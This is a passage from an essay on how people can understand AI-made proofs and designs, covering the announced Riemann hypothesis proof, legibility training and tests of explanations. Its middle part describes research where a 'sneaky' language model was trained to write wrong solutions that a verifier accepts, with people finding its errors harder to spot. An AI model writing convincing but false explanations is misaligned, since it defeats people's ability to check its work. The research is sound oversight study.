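An outline of the argument is also now available in Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which divides it into 14 components. If the zeta function had a zero with real part above ½, a certain sum over prime numbers would behave in a way the proof's main inequality rules out. The function's symmetry then rules out zeros with real part below ½. Mathematicians understand these steps well. The hard part is proving the inequality, which takes a long chain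 of constructions from modern number theory.

The other accounts stop at much the same place. Rubinstein's (2026) 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, written with three AI systems, reduces the inequality to 13 hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026) gives a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* but says that it does not derive the key arithmetic bound. Within two weeks, people had narrowed what they could not explain from the whole proof to one part, but that part is what makes the theorem true. Kevin Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", quoted by McBurnett, still seems fair.

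### Training models to be followed

Developers could also reduce the need for digestion by training models to write answers that people can follow. This takes deliberate effort. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, OpenAI researchers Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution got worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

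The researchers then trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They told the larger model either to be "helpful" and write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, or to be "sneaky" and write wrong ones that it would accept. After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as they could before any of this training. The model was more accurate than it had been at the start, but less accurate than the model trained only to be right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two models' accuracies at 60% and 80%.

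Kim and Lee avoided nearly all of this loss of accuracy by using two models, one to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier could check. Together, the models got 56.9% of problems right, against 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single model trained with roughly Kirchner's method. However, the models were small, and nobody tested whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to follow. The rewriting model also had to keep only the solver's answer, so it could replace the reasoning with something quite different. A reader could use the new reasoning to check the answer, but not to learn how the solver found it.

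More capable models don't necessarily write worse proofs. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), the most accurate models also scored highest on four of five measures of proof quality, such as conciseness. But the measures are proxies that a program can calculate, and comparing models doesn't show what any one model would lose by writing more clearly. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) finds that AI proofs tend to rebuild results from the ground up where a mathematician would cite a known theorem, a source of difficulty that readers can prepare for.

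Better tools for readers may also help. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) describes software that links each step of a written proof to its Lean version, so readers can try the step on a concrete example. An instructor preferred the descriptions of the proofs written by people who had used the software to those written by people who had used a chatbot.

### Persuasive and false

Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky model is a reason to be wary of all such explanations, because a system that learns to write clearly can also learn to present wrong answers clearly and convincingly. As training went on, people found the model's mistakes harder to spot, although the researchers caution that this part of the study may have been flawed.

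Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct but unreadable. On the day he released it, a readable 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo also appeared, written entirely by a human. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents translated Masullo's proof into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The proof failed because the whole argument depended on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

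*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) proposes a safeguard for explanations of machine-checked certificates. A system is trained to reconstruct the certificate from its own explanation, so it scores lower if the explanation omits or invents something important. An optional reward for fluent English has a weight of 0.3, against 2.0 for consistency, which discourages sacrificing accuracy for style but doesn't rule it out.

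A user can test an explanation more directly by using it to predict where the artifact will fail, which a true explanation should make possible before anyone has tried the artifact there. Vane's explanation of aspirin, for example, implies that any drug that blocks the same enzyme as thoroughly will also irritate the stomach. Mathematicians have a similar test for the Riemann proof. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function but has some zeros off the line. Anyone who understands the proof should be able to point to the step that fails for their function.

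The explanation should also identify which parts can be removed. If three of an artifact's ten parts are essential, someone guessing at random has a 1 in 120 chance of naming all three, so a correct answer is strong evidence for the explanation. Someone who thought of Thompson's evolved circuit as an ordinary arrangement of switches would have predicted that its unconnected cells did nothing. Switching those cells off would have shown that they affected the circuit.

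Finally, someone with a true explanation should be able to improve or adapt the artifact faster than someone who has only its test results. The symmetries of the 48-multiplication method passed this test by helping mathematicians remove the complex numbers. The Riemann proof has partly passed it too. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the proof's method to whole families of related number systems, assuming three published theorems. But an AI system can make such an extension without any person understanding it, so the test must be applied to the people who claim to understand.

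Like trials, these tests can miss harm that takes a long time to appear. The explanation behind Vioxx passed its test on ulcers within months, but the extra heart attacks and strokes the drug caused showed up only after about 18 months of treatment.

### One explanation, hundreds of results

The Riemann proof attracted so much effort because it settled the most famous problem in mathematics. Most of OpenAI's 722 October papers will get less attention. If a specialist needed a month to digest each one, all of them would take 60 years of work. Tao expects proofs to arrive faster than people can verify them, to be verified faster than anyone can write them up, and to be published faster than the field can absorb them.

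AI can speed up explanation too. Rubinstein had a first draft of 164 pages the day after the release. McBurnett is hopeful, and points out that AI did much of the searching, drafting and checking behind the explanations so far. But people still have to read the drafts and check whether they are true, and the number of people who can do that grows slowly. Faster explanation also isn't enough if production speeds up more. Suppose people adopt 100 opaque artifacts a year and explain 60 of them, leaving 40 unexplained. If adoption doubles and explanation increases by half, 110 will be left unexplained each year.

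Many AI-made designs, proofs and procedures will never need an explanation, because people will soon stop using them. That helps only if the replacement is easier to understand. Aspirin stayed the same for the 72 years it took researchers to work out how it works, but software may change several times before anyone has explained the first version.

Historical cases are little help in estimating how often explanations arrive. Aspirin was explained after 72 years and citrus fruit after almost 200, while general anaesthesia is still unexplained after about 180. All three are famous treatments that researchers had strong reasons to study, and people rarely write histories of things that nobody ever explained. To learn the true rate, someone would have to list opaque artifacts when people adopt them, then check years later which explanations had passed the tests.
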